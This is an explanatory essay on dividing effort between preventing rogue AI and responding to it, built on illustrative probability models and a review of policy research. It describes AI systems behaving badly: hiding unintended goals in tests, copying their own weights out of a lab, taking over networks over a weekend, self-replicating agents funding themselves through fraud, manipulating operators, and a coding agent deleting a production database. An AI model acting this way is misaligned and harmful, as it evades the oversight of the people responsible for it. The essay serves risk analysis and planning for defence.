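# Dividing effort between preventing rogue AI and preparing to respond to it

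## Prevention, response and the dispute over speed

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that acts outside its operators' control and against their intentions. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised this worry early in the history of computing. Most of the remedies researchers have proposed since then aim to prevent such a system from arising. A smaller body of work covers what companies and governments should do if one arises anyway, including how they would notice it, who could switch it off, and how hospitals and power grids would cope in the meantime. Money and expertise are limited, so somebody has to decide how much each kind of work should get. The right answer depends heavily on how much time a rogue system would leave people to react, which nobody yet knows.

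### Rogue AI and loss of control

Officials and researchers more often use the term "loss of control", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. One widely backed definition comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts. It defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many different kinds of task) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

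The first half of that phrase matters because it means the 2026 wording covers cases where recovery is difficult but possible. The 2025 wording was "no clear path to regaining control". In a playbook for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this left it open whether such cases counted as loss of control. If loss of control were final by definition, nobody could do anything useful once it had happened.

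A system can go rogue without any loss of control in this sense. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and engineers shut it down within the hour: that is a rogue AI incident, but a cheap one to end. It helps to split the path to disaster into two steps. Call the chance that an incident begins c, and the chance that it then escapes containment g. Loss of control through a rogue system requires both. (People could also lose control with no rogue system involved, by handing over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets this "passive" kind apart from the "active" kind, in which a system works around or against human oversight.)

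Other definitions are much looser. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues note that this arguably covers incidents that have already happened, such as a coding system wiping a company's production database after its users told it to change nothing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes that, on the loosest reading, even a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails counts. The paper treats loss of control as a matter of degree, varying in both severity and timing.

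Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and it costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Four of the 12 ended in extinction, and most of the rest were bounded, the category where response can help most. These counts only cover scenarios that people have written down, so they don't show which outcome is more likely.

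### What counts as prevention and what counts as response

Prevention means lowering c, the chance that an incident begins. Governments or laboratories can limit training runs, for instance by withholding the computing power for a larger model until its developer meets agreed safety conditions. Researchers can work on alignment, which means getting a model's goals to match what its developers intend. Companies can guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

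Response is the effort to detect, contain and remove a rogue system after an incident has begun. Detection requires monitoring, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators to watch, including scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend) and the manipulation of human operators. Someone must then have the authority to shut systems down. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the British government lacks the powers it would need to intervene in a crisis, as summarised in Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. Plans also need rehearsal. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American policy research institute, in which participants played the senior committee of the US National Security Council and had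 to recommend how the government should respond to a "robot insurgency".

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containment, which cuts a rogue system off from the data centres, networks and electricity it runs on, from threat neutralisation, which removes it for good. Neutralisation has to come before anyone lifts the containment measures, because dormant copies on other machines could start up again once the networks came back. For accidents in which AI systems interact too quickly for people to follow, he recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. For a system that resists, he recommends a series of increasingly severe steps. Officials would authorise each step and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

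Almost all response measures cost money before anything has gone wrong. Someone has to install a circuit breaker before anyone can trip it, and a legislature cannot easily draft emergency powers during an emergency. "Response" therefore includes capacity that people build in advance and use only afterwards, so it competes with prevention for the same budget in the same years.

Resilience is society's ability to keep functioning through an incident and the measures taken against it. Offline backups, spare generating capacity and secure food and medicine supplies all contribute. Gruetzemacher argues that resilience also makes response more credible, because officials are more likely to order a network shutdown in time if they know it will do only manageable harm. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, to cover resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards.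 They count making a shock less likely as part of resisting it, so their definition includes prevention. They acknowledge that the categories overlap.

Several measures serve both prevention and response. Strong security around model weights keeps thieves out and makes it harder for a rogue system to copy itself elsewhere, so it lowers both c and g. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), even lists alignment work and weight security under containment. Similarly, if a company gives an AI agent access only to the files and tools its task requires, the agent has fewer opportunities to start trouble and less reach if trouble starts. Anyone who adds up "prevention spending" and "response spending" has to judge how to classify such measures, and two careful people could arrive at quite different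 totals.

### A fast scenario and a slow one

A threat model is an account of how a rogue system would arise, spread and do harm. The two below are illustrations that combine elements common in the literature.

In the fast scenario, an advanced model does much of a laboratory's research and has broad access to the company's computers. It has acquired goals that its developers did not intend, and its behaviour in tests does not reveal them. On a Friday night it copies its weights to servers outside the company. It then uses software flaws that no one else has found to enter cloud providers, telephone networks and power companies. By Sunday it is running in so many places that switching off any one of them makes no difference. An engineer notices strange traffic on Saturday but takes until Monday to persuade anyone with the authority to act. By then the system controls the networks that responders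 would have used to coordinate. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short phase in which a capable system has escaped but has not yet built backup infrastructure, and in this scenario the window closes over a weekend.

The slow one involves much less capable agents. They copy themselves onto rented servers, which they pay for through petty fraud, and onto poorly secured home devices. Each copy is easy to delete, but there are a great many. Over several months, cloud companies spot suspicious accounts, banks trace the payments, security firms circulate descriptions of the code, and regulators order hosting companies to check their customers' identities. The clean-up costs billions, and some copies linger for years on neglected machines, but the agents never come close to doing irreversible harm.

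The same response spending does much more good in the slow scenario than in the fast one. In an illustration with invented numbers, c is 10% in both scenarios. In the slow scenario, £100 million of monitoring and shutdown capacity cuts g from 40% to 20%, so the chance of losing control falls from 4% to 2%. In the fast scenario, the same capacity mostly arrives too late and cuts g only from 95% to 94%, so the chance falls from 9.5% to 9.4%. The reduction is twenty times as large in the slow scenario. Prevention that halved c would halve the chance of losing control in both scenarios, because it acts before a response is needed.

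Whether a scenario is fast depends partly on the defenders, because the time between the start of an incident and the decisive harm has to be compared with the time people need to notice, decide and act. An automatic cut-off that triggers on Friday night makes the first story much milder. A slow incident, however, gives defenders no extra time to act if they don't notice it. Stix and colleagues discuss "suspended" loss of control, in which a system might be accumulating resources while nobody knows that anything is wrong. Even if it unfolds over months, such a case may be no easier to contain than the weekend breakout.

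Experts disagree about which kind of scenario to expect, and about whether to expect either. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others hold that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. This last position assumes that the monitoring is funded. The hypothesised scenarios also differ in how quickly they unfold, and Gruetzemacher warns that some could outpace human decision-making. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet cause loss of control. Some months later, by OpenAI's own account, its agents broke into the AI firm Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues also noted a lack of detailed threat modelling, which is a large part of why the dispute persists. For now, the probability q that the scenario is fast is a matter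 of judgement.

### Who divides the effort, and what they are dividing

No single person or body decides how the whole effort is divided. Laboratories decide how to train their models, how to guard the weights and what permissions to grant. Governments can fund research, and only they can compel several companies at once to shut down, or order a power cut. Philanthropic funders mostly choose which researchers to support. Each makes its own allocation, and because nobody coordinates these decisions, the overall split may well be lopsided. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create, and that individual actors tend to underinvest in resilience because its benefits are spread so thinly across society.

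Money for this work is scarce. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, and at most £4 million in total, for projects to safeguard societal systems. Bengio and colleagues report this figure along with the far larger $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. Resilience funding of this sort also covers problems such as fake media that have little to do with rogue AI. They also mention that the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, but do not say how much of it will go there.

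Skilled people may be even scarcer. *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), puts the number of AI safety researchers worldwide at about 1,100. A grant can move some of them from alignment to incident response within months, but it cannot quickly produce more researchers. Political attention is similarly limited, since a minister who spends a parliamentary session on emergency shutdown powers has less time for limits on AI training.

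In the simplest version, the goal is to divide a fixed budget between lowering c and lowering g so as to minimise the expected harm, c × g × L, where L is the harm that follows if containment fails. A fuller account would add the damage from incidents that responders do contain, and the damage from the response itself, which could be large. Gruetzemacher's most drastic measures, the emergency shutdown of power and production, would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical, food and water supplies. The best division also depends on whose harm counts and how much. A funder who cares only about extinction will give no credit for containing a bounded incident unless it could have grown into something worse, whereas a finance ministry would count every billion lost.

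### Where the effort has gone so far

Gruetzemacher writes that the literature deals almost exclusively with alignment and prevention. This is best taken as an informed impression, because he is arguing for a response framework and does not count papers. The dates of the works he lists do support it, since nearly all the direct work on responding to loss of control comes from 2025 and 2026. One earlier work, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), examined how well the US federal government could detect and prepare for urgent AI threats, with loss of control as one of its three scenarios.

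In a July 2025 RAND report, Somani and colleagues describe three parts of response work. For detection, they want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for spotting it, and to share information, including on who is using large amounts of computing power. For escalation, they recommend protocols that developers practise regularly, channels for whistleblowers, and possibly a legal duty to report incidents. For containment, they recommend quick and flexible measures, but warn that even these may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, as in the fast scenario.

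Apollo's playbook, which followed in November 2025, focuses much more on prevention than its name suggests. Its practical advice is about limiting where companies deploy AI systems, what tools and resources those systems can reach, and what they are permitted to do. Stix and colleagues then argue that commercial and strategic pressure will weaken these limits until some system has enough access and ability to cause a disaster as soon as it malfunctions. Since they doubt that anyone can rule out every malfunction, they consider it highly likely that society will eventually face a loss-of-control threat.

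The argument is suggestive but not conclusive. Even if some system eventually malfunctions, it may not be one with dangerous access, and they do not estimate how likely any particular scenario is. But if they are even roughly right, prevention alone will not be enough. They therefore call for "wide-reaching" and "easy-to-enact" emergency response plans, but do not work out what these would contain.

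Governments have also begun to act. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In the United States, the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) named incident response as one of three capacities the federal government should build. A British minister told Parliament in February 2026 that the government's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but a register entry does not provide a team with a plan and the legal power to carry it out.

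Company policies show a similar imbalance. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve AI companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how the companies plan to manage risks as they build more capable models. Somani and colleagues found that such frameworks took no consistent approach to escalation, and that there was no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

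## Dividing a budget when the threat is understood

Spending far more on prevention than on response can be the right choice if response could do little good, or would cost much more than prevention for the same result. A planner needs to know how much a given amount of money spent on either one would reduce the risk. Nobody knows this well for rogue AI, but the logic is easiest to follow if we first assume the planner does.

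### The halving rule

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence between a hazard and the end of the species. Prevention stops a catastrophe from occurring, response stops it from reaching a global scale, and resilience allows enough people to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. (This is a narrower sense of "resilience" than the usual one, which includes keeping the hospitals open.) A hazard has to get past every layer to cause extinction, so the probability of extinction, p, is a product:

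p = c × g × e

For rogue AI, c is again the chance that an incident begins, and g is the chance that it then escapes containment, here on a global scale. The new term, e, is the chance that the resulting catastrophe ends in extinction.

Projects are easier to compare by the proportion they cut from one of these chances than by the number of percentage points. Halving c, g or e halves p, because p is their product. Cutting c by 0.1, however, lowers p by 0.1 × g × e, so the value of a percentage point depends on the other two layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which of the three probabilities the available money could halve the most times.

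In an example with invented numbers, c is 40% and g is 4%. One project would cut c to 30%, and another at the same price would cut g to 2%. The second project would halve the risk of extinction, while the first would lower it by only a quarter, despite removing ten percentage points instead of two.

Under this rule, the best division of a budget doesn't depend on the starting values of c, g and e. Two planners who disagree about whether c is 1% or 20% can still agree on how to divide a budget if they agree on the proportion by which each project would reduce c, g or e. They would still disagree about how large the budget should be.

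### A layer that money cannot improve

The starting value does give some indication of cost, because a probability close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a smaller one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the example of a large asteroid. People could work on prevention by scanning the sky and deflecting the asteroid, or on resilience by securing food production against a long winter. But a strike would cause global damage almost at once, leaving little chance to stop the damage from spreading. Because g is close to 1 and prohibitively expensive to reduce, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend nothing on response.

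A high g does not by itself justify this. In a town with no fire brigade, most house fires will destroy the house, but the first fire engine would make a great difference. The asteroid's g is high for physical reasons that money cannot change. With rogue AI, g might be high because the system moves too fast for anyone to stop it, which would favor spending on prevention, or because nobody has yet built the means to try, which would favor spending on response.

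Cotton-Barratt and colleagues briefly consider an AI case, which they call more speculative, in which an AI agent improves itself unexpectedly quickly and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. They class this as a "leverage" risk, meaning that the damage grows enormously in very few steps. Responders would have few chances to intervene, but blocking even one step would achieve a lot, so response may be worth funding if it targets such a step. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are less hopeful about the final layer, because an intelligent adversary that wants nobody to survive can anticipate people's survival plans. If they are right, e may be hard to reduce, and the choice is mainly between prevention and response.

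Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, take a stronger view of irreversible harm. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper with illustrative parameters, they prove that no amount of detection can substitute for prevention when an AI agent's action is irreversible. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept such an action, which amounts to setting g at 1. The result is a sound guide to what a planner should do if response is impossible, but it provides no evidence about how often that is the case.

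### Why a larger budget favours a split

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend funding every layer when each has a decent chance of stopping the hazard, because returns diminish. As the best opportunities in one layer run out, at some point the next pound does as much good in another. A small budget may run out before that point, so they conclude that defence in depth tends to be best "if and only if" the total budget is relatively large.

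Suppose, using invented numbers, that e is fixed, that spending x units on prevention divides c by (1 + x/10)², and that spending y units on response divides g by (1 + y/10). The first unit of prevention lowers c by about 17%, while the first unit of response lowers g by only about 9%, so spending should start with prevention. After ten units of prevention, the next unit lowers c by only about 9%, and response becomes equally attractive.

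The best division of a larger budget depends on the proportional reduction from the next small amount of spending, which is 2/(10 + x) per unit for prevention and 1/(10 + y) for response. Setting these equal gives x = 10 + 2y, so a budget of 40 units is best split into 30 for prevention and 10 for response. If the budget is 10 units or fewer, all of it should go to prevention.

| Budget | Best division (prevention / response) | Risk left, best division | Risk left, all to prevention | Risk left, equal division |
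|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 / 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | about 1/3.4 |
| 40 | 30 / 10 | 1/32 | 1/25 | 1/27 |
| 100 | 70 / 30 | 1/256 | 1/121 | 1/216 |

*Illustration with invented numbers. Each fraction is the share of the original risk that remains.*

The result for 40 units is easier to see by counting halvings. The first four halvings of c take roughly 4, 6, 8 and 12 units, or 30 in total. A fifth would take about 17, while the first halving of g takes only 10, so the remaining 10 units are better used on g. Together, the five halvings leave 1/32 of the risk.

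The table also shows that moderate errors do little harm once the budget is large. With 40 units, a planner who knows nothing about the two curves and divides the money equally does slightly better than one who puts it all into prevention, even though prevention is the more productive layer in this example.

The budget at which a split starts to make sense depends on how much the layers differ at the outset. If both c and g fell according to the gentler formula, an equal split would be best from the first unit. So "only if" is a reasonable rule of thumb for layers that differ a good deal, but it does not hold in general.

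Splitting the budget makes sense only if each further halving in the favoured layer costs more than the last. Suppose instead that halving c always costs 10 units and halving g always costs 15 (invented numbers again). A budget of 60 buys six halvings of c, which leaves 1/64 of the risk. An equal division buys three halvings of c and two of g, which leaves 1/32. However large the budget becomes, the planner should spend all of it on the cheaper layer. Someone watching percentage points would see c fall from 40% to 20%, then to 10%, then to 5%, and might well conclude that prevention was becoming less effective, even though each halving still cost 10 units.

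Evidence from ordinary emergency planning doesn't establish whether this condition holds. *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (2025) applied a budget model covering several hazards to Iowa and found that each addition to the budget reduced expected consequences by less than the one before. The same pattern would appear if each halving cost the same amount. The paper also concludes that better estimates of how well individual projects work could improve the allocation, and planners dealing with rogue AI have much less evidence for such estimates than Iowa's emergency managers do.

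The calculation also includes only a one-time cost for each halving. Nagaraj and Lee argue that detection loses its value as adversaries become more capable, so defenders have to keep rebuilding it, whereas permanently removing a dangerous capability also protects against every later adversary. If they are right, a halving of g that looks cheap this year could be expensive over a decade. The same could be true of preventive measures that need constant updating, such as security around model weights.

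### Self-protection and self-insurance

Economists studied a similar choice long before anyone applied it to extinction. In 1972 Ehrlich and Becker distinguished self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. *Prevention and precaution*, Courbage, Rey and Treich's survey of the work that followed, gives everyday examples: stronger locks make a burglary less likely, sprinklers limit the damage from a fire, and good brakes make a car accident both less likely and less severe. Preventing rogue AI incidents is self-protection, and responding to them is self-insurance because it reduces the expected loss once an incident has begun.

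Two measures are substitutes if having more of one makes people want less of the other, and complements if it makes them want more. Ehrlich and Becker showed that self-insurance is a substitute for insurance bought on the market. If premiums rise while the probability of loss stays the same, people buy less insurance and do more to limit the damage themselves. Self-protection can be a substitute or a complement. Insurance reduces what people stand to lose, which weakens their reason to prevent the loss, but an insurer that charges careful customers less gives them a new reason to be careful.

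Countries can't usually buy insurance against national disasters, so the way self-protection and self-insurance affect each other matters more for them. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, note that economists had given this little attention. They imagine an island that suffers floods. Without dikes, a flood comes every other year. With six-foot dikes it comes every six years, and with fifteen-foot dikes every eleven. The islanders can also stockpile food. To have 100 pounds ready for the flood, they must put aside 20 pounds in each of the five dry years behind the lower dikes, but only 10 pounds in each of the ten dry years behind the higher ones. Because higher dikes reduce the amount the islanders must put aside each year, in some versions of the model an island that builds them also chooses to store more food, which makes protection and insurance complements.

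Response capacity for rogue AI mostly doesn't work like a stockpile. A flood uses up the food, and the islanders refill the store in the dry years. A monitoring team has to draw its salaries every year, however rarely an incident occurs. Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that c is 10% a year, an escape would cost £100 billion, and a response team lowers g from 40% to 20%. The team saves £2 billion a year on average. If better prevention halves c, the same team saves only £1 billion. At a price of £1.5 billion a year it would be worth having in the first case and not in the second, so here the two are substitutes. (People may also simply become less careful once a good response team exists, but that is a matter of behaviour rather than arithmetic.)

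This differs from the halving rule, under which halving g is worth the same whatever c is, because the two apply to planners with different options for the money. A planner with a fixed sum for reducing one risk cares only about proportional reductions in that risk. A finance ministry that could spend the money on schools instead cares about the total pounds saved, so it has less reason to pay for response when prevention works well.

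Separate agencies may also divide the money badly. Ihori and McGuire show that if one agency builds dikes and another manages stockpiles, spending on dikes can fall to zero when the first ignores how much its dikes save the second. The clearest version of this result assumes insurance so complete that a flood year is no worse than a dry one, and no response team could offer that against loss of control. But even without such insurance, an agency that ignores the savings it creates for others will spend too little.

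Courbage and colleagues report that, in the basic economic model, greater aversion to risk always increases spending on self-insurance but sometimes reduces spending on self-protection (prevention). If prevention fails, the victim suffers the loss and is poorer still for having spent the money, whereas self-insurance reduces the loss when it occurs. The result no longer holds when self-insurance is unreliable, because the worst outcome is then to suffer the full loss after paying for a response that failed. This reason for holding back on prevention also depends on people surviving with less money, so it does not apply to the most extreme outcomes, such as extinction.

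### When layers fail together

The formula p = c × g × e holds even when the layers are connected, because g is already the chance of escape given that an incident has begun. But people may estimate g as if the layers were independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how large the resulting error can be. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same cases, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

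Connections between layers also undermine the halving rule, because halving c halves the risk only if prevention removes the incidents that are easy for responders and those that are hard in equal proportion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that c is 10%, and that half of all incidents involve clumsy systems and half involve deceptive ones. Responders fail against 10% of the clumsy systems and 90% of the deceptive ones, so g is 50% overall and the chance of an escape is 5%. A new training method that eliminated all the clumsy incidents would halve c, but g would rise to 90% because only deceptive systems would remain, and the chance of an escape would fall only to 4.5%. Eliminating the deceptive incidents instead would also halve c, but would reduce the chance of an escape to 0.5%.

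Accidents in other fields show how a single cause can defeat several safeguards. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a bomb that fell from an aircraft as it broke up. The bomb had four safety mechanisms, but the fall disengaged one and the break-up disabled two more. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra traffic to the one where they collided, and the congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

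AI systems may be particularly prone to this problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about using AI models to write, protect and test software, cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If a company uses similar models to check a new system before release and to monitor it afterwards, a deception that fools the first check may well fool the second. Nagaraj and Lee similarly argue that when large numbers of agents share one underlying model, a fault in that model affects all of them at once, so adding more agents as backups doesn't remove the worst losses.

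Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. One of the conditions was a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which could also defeat responders. Their analysis is theoretical, so it can't show how often the techniques would fail together. They still conclude that a safeguard that fails for different reasons from the others can deserve priority even if it fails more often. This is an argument for response measures that don't depend on AI monitors or on successful alignment, such as a power switch that a person can operate by hand.

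Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out interactions between layers, which can be helpful or harmful. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic, for instance, could slow research on a treatment but also hinder terrorists. They also advise planners to ensure that a disaster cannot disable the response to it, for example by not storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. A plan for responding to a rogue AI has the same flaw if it relies on email, which the AI might be able to disable.

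Common causes affect the size of the budget as well as its division. Courbage, Loubergé and Peter (2017) studied people who face several risks at once and can spend money to make each less likely. They found that stronger dependence between the risks raises the total people should spend on prevention, provided that returns to prevention do not increase.

### Counting more than extinction

The halving rule treats the layers equally because it considers only extinction. One critic of the paper objected that the early layers are used far more often than the last one, and that their benefits in less severe disasters could justify spending the most on prevention, less on response and the least on resilience. Cotton-Barratt questioned the critic's method, which estimated the value of saving lives at different levels of severity without analysing extinction directly. But he agreed that society should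 devote a larger share of its effort to response, and especially to prevention, than the paper's calculation implies, because people care about many things besides avoiding extinction.

A small change to the formula shows why. Leaving extinction aside, let A be the harm from an incident even if responders contain it, and B the additional harm if it escapes. The expected harm is then c × (A + g × B). Halving c halves all of this, but halving g does not reduce c × A. Suppose, using invented numbers, that c is 10%, g is 20%, A is £1 billion and B is £20 billion. The expected harm is £500 million, and halving c saves £250 million while halving g saves £200 million. Prevention is better value if the two cost the same, but response is better value if halving g costs less than four-fifths as much as halving c.

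## How the odds of a fast scenario change the division

So far g, the chance that an incident escapes containment, has had a single value. A planner who cannot tell whether an incident would unfold over a weekend or over several months has to work with two. In the fast scenario responders arrive too late, so g stays at 1 however much they have spent. In the slow scenario spending lowers it. If q is the probability that an incident is fast, then

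risk = c(x) × [q + (1 − q) × g(y)]

Here x is spending on prevention, y is spending on response, and g(y) is the chance of escape in the slow scenario only. The term in square brackets is the overall chance that an incident escapes. Response spending cannot reduce this chance below q, but prevention has no such floor.

### Worked shares

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that c = 1/(1 + x), g = 1/(1 + y), and the planner has 4 units to spend. One unit of prevention halves the chance of an incident, and all four cut it to a fifth. Response is equally productive in the slow scenario, so only q can make an uneven division better. The risk simplifies to (1 + qy) / [(1 + x)(1 + y)], and the planner chooses y to minimize it.

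| Probability that the scenario is fast (q) | Best share for response | Risk left, best division | Risk left, all to prevention | Risk left, equal division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 11.1% | 20% | 11.1% |
| 20% | about 33% | 14.8% | 20% | 15.6% |
| 50% | about 16% | 18.5% | 20% | 22.2% |
| 80% or more | 0% | 20% | 20% | 28.9% or more |

*Illustration with invented numbers. Without any spending the risk would be 100%.*

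The best share for response falls quickly as q, the probability of a fast scenario, rises. When q is 50%, the best division gives response only about a sixth of the money, because response works only in the slow scenario while prevention works in both. An equal division does better than putting everything into prevention only if q is below 40%. Modest errors in estimating q add little risk. A planner who assumes that q is 20% when it is really 50% ends up with a risk of about 19.5%, compared with 18.5% for the best division.

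The point at which response drops out altogether depends on the budget. Imagine that the planner has put all B units into prevention and is thinking of moving a sliver of the last one. The first sliver of response lowers the overall chance of escape at a rate of 1 − q per unit, since it works only in the slow scenario. The last sliver of prevention lowers c at a proportional rate of 1/(B + 1) per unit. Moving the money helps if 1 − q is larger than 1/(B + 1), which is the same as saying

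q < B/(B + 1)

With 4 units, the cut-off is 80%. It is 50% with 1 unit, 90% with 9 and 99% with 99. With a large enough budget, some effort on response is therefore justified even when the fast scenario is much more likely, because the easiest prevention work has already been done.

The best amount of effort to put into response may be small. With 99 units in total and q at 90%, it is about 2.2 units. With q at 50%, raising the total effort from 4 units to 99 raises the best amount for response from about 0.6 units to about 8, but lowers its share of the total from 16% to 8%. The share falls because once responders have dealt with most slow incidents, the fast ones remain, and only prevention can reduce those.

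A unit is the amount of money needed to halve the chance of an incident from its starting level. If all the money society is willing to spend on prevention could not halve that chance, B is below 1 and the cut-off is below 50%. A high cost of prevention does not favour response in this example, because response costs the same per halving and works less often. If response were only half as productive as prevention, so that g = 1/(1 + y/2), the cut-off with 4 units would fall from 80% to 60%.

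### Changing the assumptions

The formula assumes that prevention works equally well against every source of an incident, but actual proposals are narrower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². Inspectors could enforce these limits against companies with large data centres, because thousands of specialised chips are hard to hide.

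Small developers would become a problem later. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would not need approval. They therefore also want to restrict research into better algorithms. They warn that progress can come in jumps, and cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as worth about two years of ordinary progress.

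Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fifth of the original chance of an incident comes from developers that prevention cannot reach. With 4 units and q at 50%, response's best share rises from 16% to about 31%, and the cut-off rises from 80% to 91%. This assumes that incidents at these developers are as likely to be slow as any others. If a small laboratory could build a system that takes over in a weekend, response would not help there either.

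Prevention might also miss slow incidents in particular. Better alignment work at the leading companies would do little about crude agents that amateurs assemble from freely available models. If prevention acts only on fast incidents and response only on slow ones, the risk becomes a sum, q × c(x) + (1 − q) × g(y). With the same invented curves and a budget of 4 units, the best split gives response half the budget when q is 50%, a quarter when q is 80%, and nothing only when q is above 96%.

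Prevention might instead catch clumsy systems, which responders could have handled, and miss the capable ones. Neither kind of spending would then help in the fast scenario, both would help in the slow one, and an equal division would be best for any q below 100%. Two planners who agree on q can therefore still divide a budget differently if they disagree about which incidents prevention would stop.

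Size matters as well as speed. The formula counts every escape as an equal loss, but many slow scenarios end in what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control, which is damaging but not permanent. A planner can allow for this by weighting each probability by the harm. Suppose that q is 20% and that an escape in the slow scenario does a quarter as much harm as one in the fast scenario. The weights are then 0.2 for fast and 0.8 × ¼ = 0.2 for slow, so the planner should divide the money as if q were 50%, and response's share falls from 33% to 16%. If the slow scenario did a sixteenth as much harm, response would get nothing. (These numbers are again invented.)

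Response can deserve a larger share of effort if a fast incident would cause only partial loss. Responders who are too late to prevent a disaster may still protect some hospitals or keep some regions off the network. If the best possible response could save half of what a fast incident would otherwise destroy, a q of 80% has the same effect on the division as a q of 40%, and response's best share rises from zero to about 21%. Planners who expect fast incidents to cause human extinction cannot use this argument, because there would be nothing left to save.

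### The case for putting prevention first

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares set out the best-known argument for prevention in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their concern is artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Training rewards a system for succeeding, and they expect this to give the system goals of its own. Engineers cannot read those goals from billions of numerical weights, so they cannot check that they are the ones they wanted. A superintelligence with other goals would have little reason to keep people alive.

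Yudkowsky and Soares also think it would win. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises their book's argument that such a system could think thousands of times faster than a person, copy itself within minutes, and use strategies from areas of science that people have not yet discovered. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, adds that it would not make a clumsy early attempt that let people shut it down at the last second, and that any incident people survived and learned from would almost necessarily involve a much less capable AI.

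This amounts to claiming that q is close to 1 for sufficiently capable systems. A system that hid until it could no longer lose would leave defenders no time to act, even if the incident took years to unfold.

Scher and colleagues conclude that the halt should come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because once such a system exists, merely running it could be catastrophic, and governments would have to control every computer able to run it. They do not think better defences can substitute for a halt. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may be much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually have the advantage, as they might in cybersecurity, AI could be able to attack critical systems before anyone has secured them. A superintelligence might also invent attacks that no one has prepared for.

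Their colleagues Barnett and Scher see value in response. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they propose an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. It includes the ability to respond rapidly to a rogue system, and they list emergency response plans among the most important research topics. But they consider rapid response insufficient without the ability to sustain a halt for years, possibly decades, while researchers work out how to build advanced AI safely.

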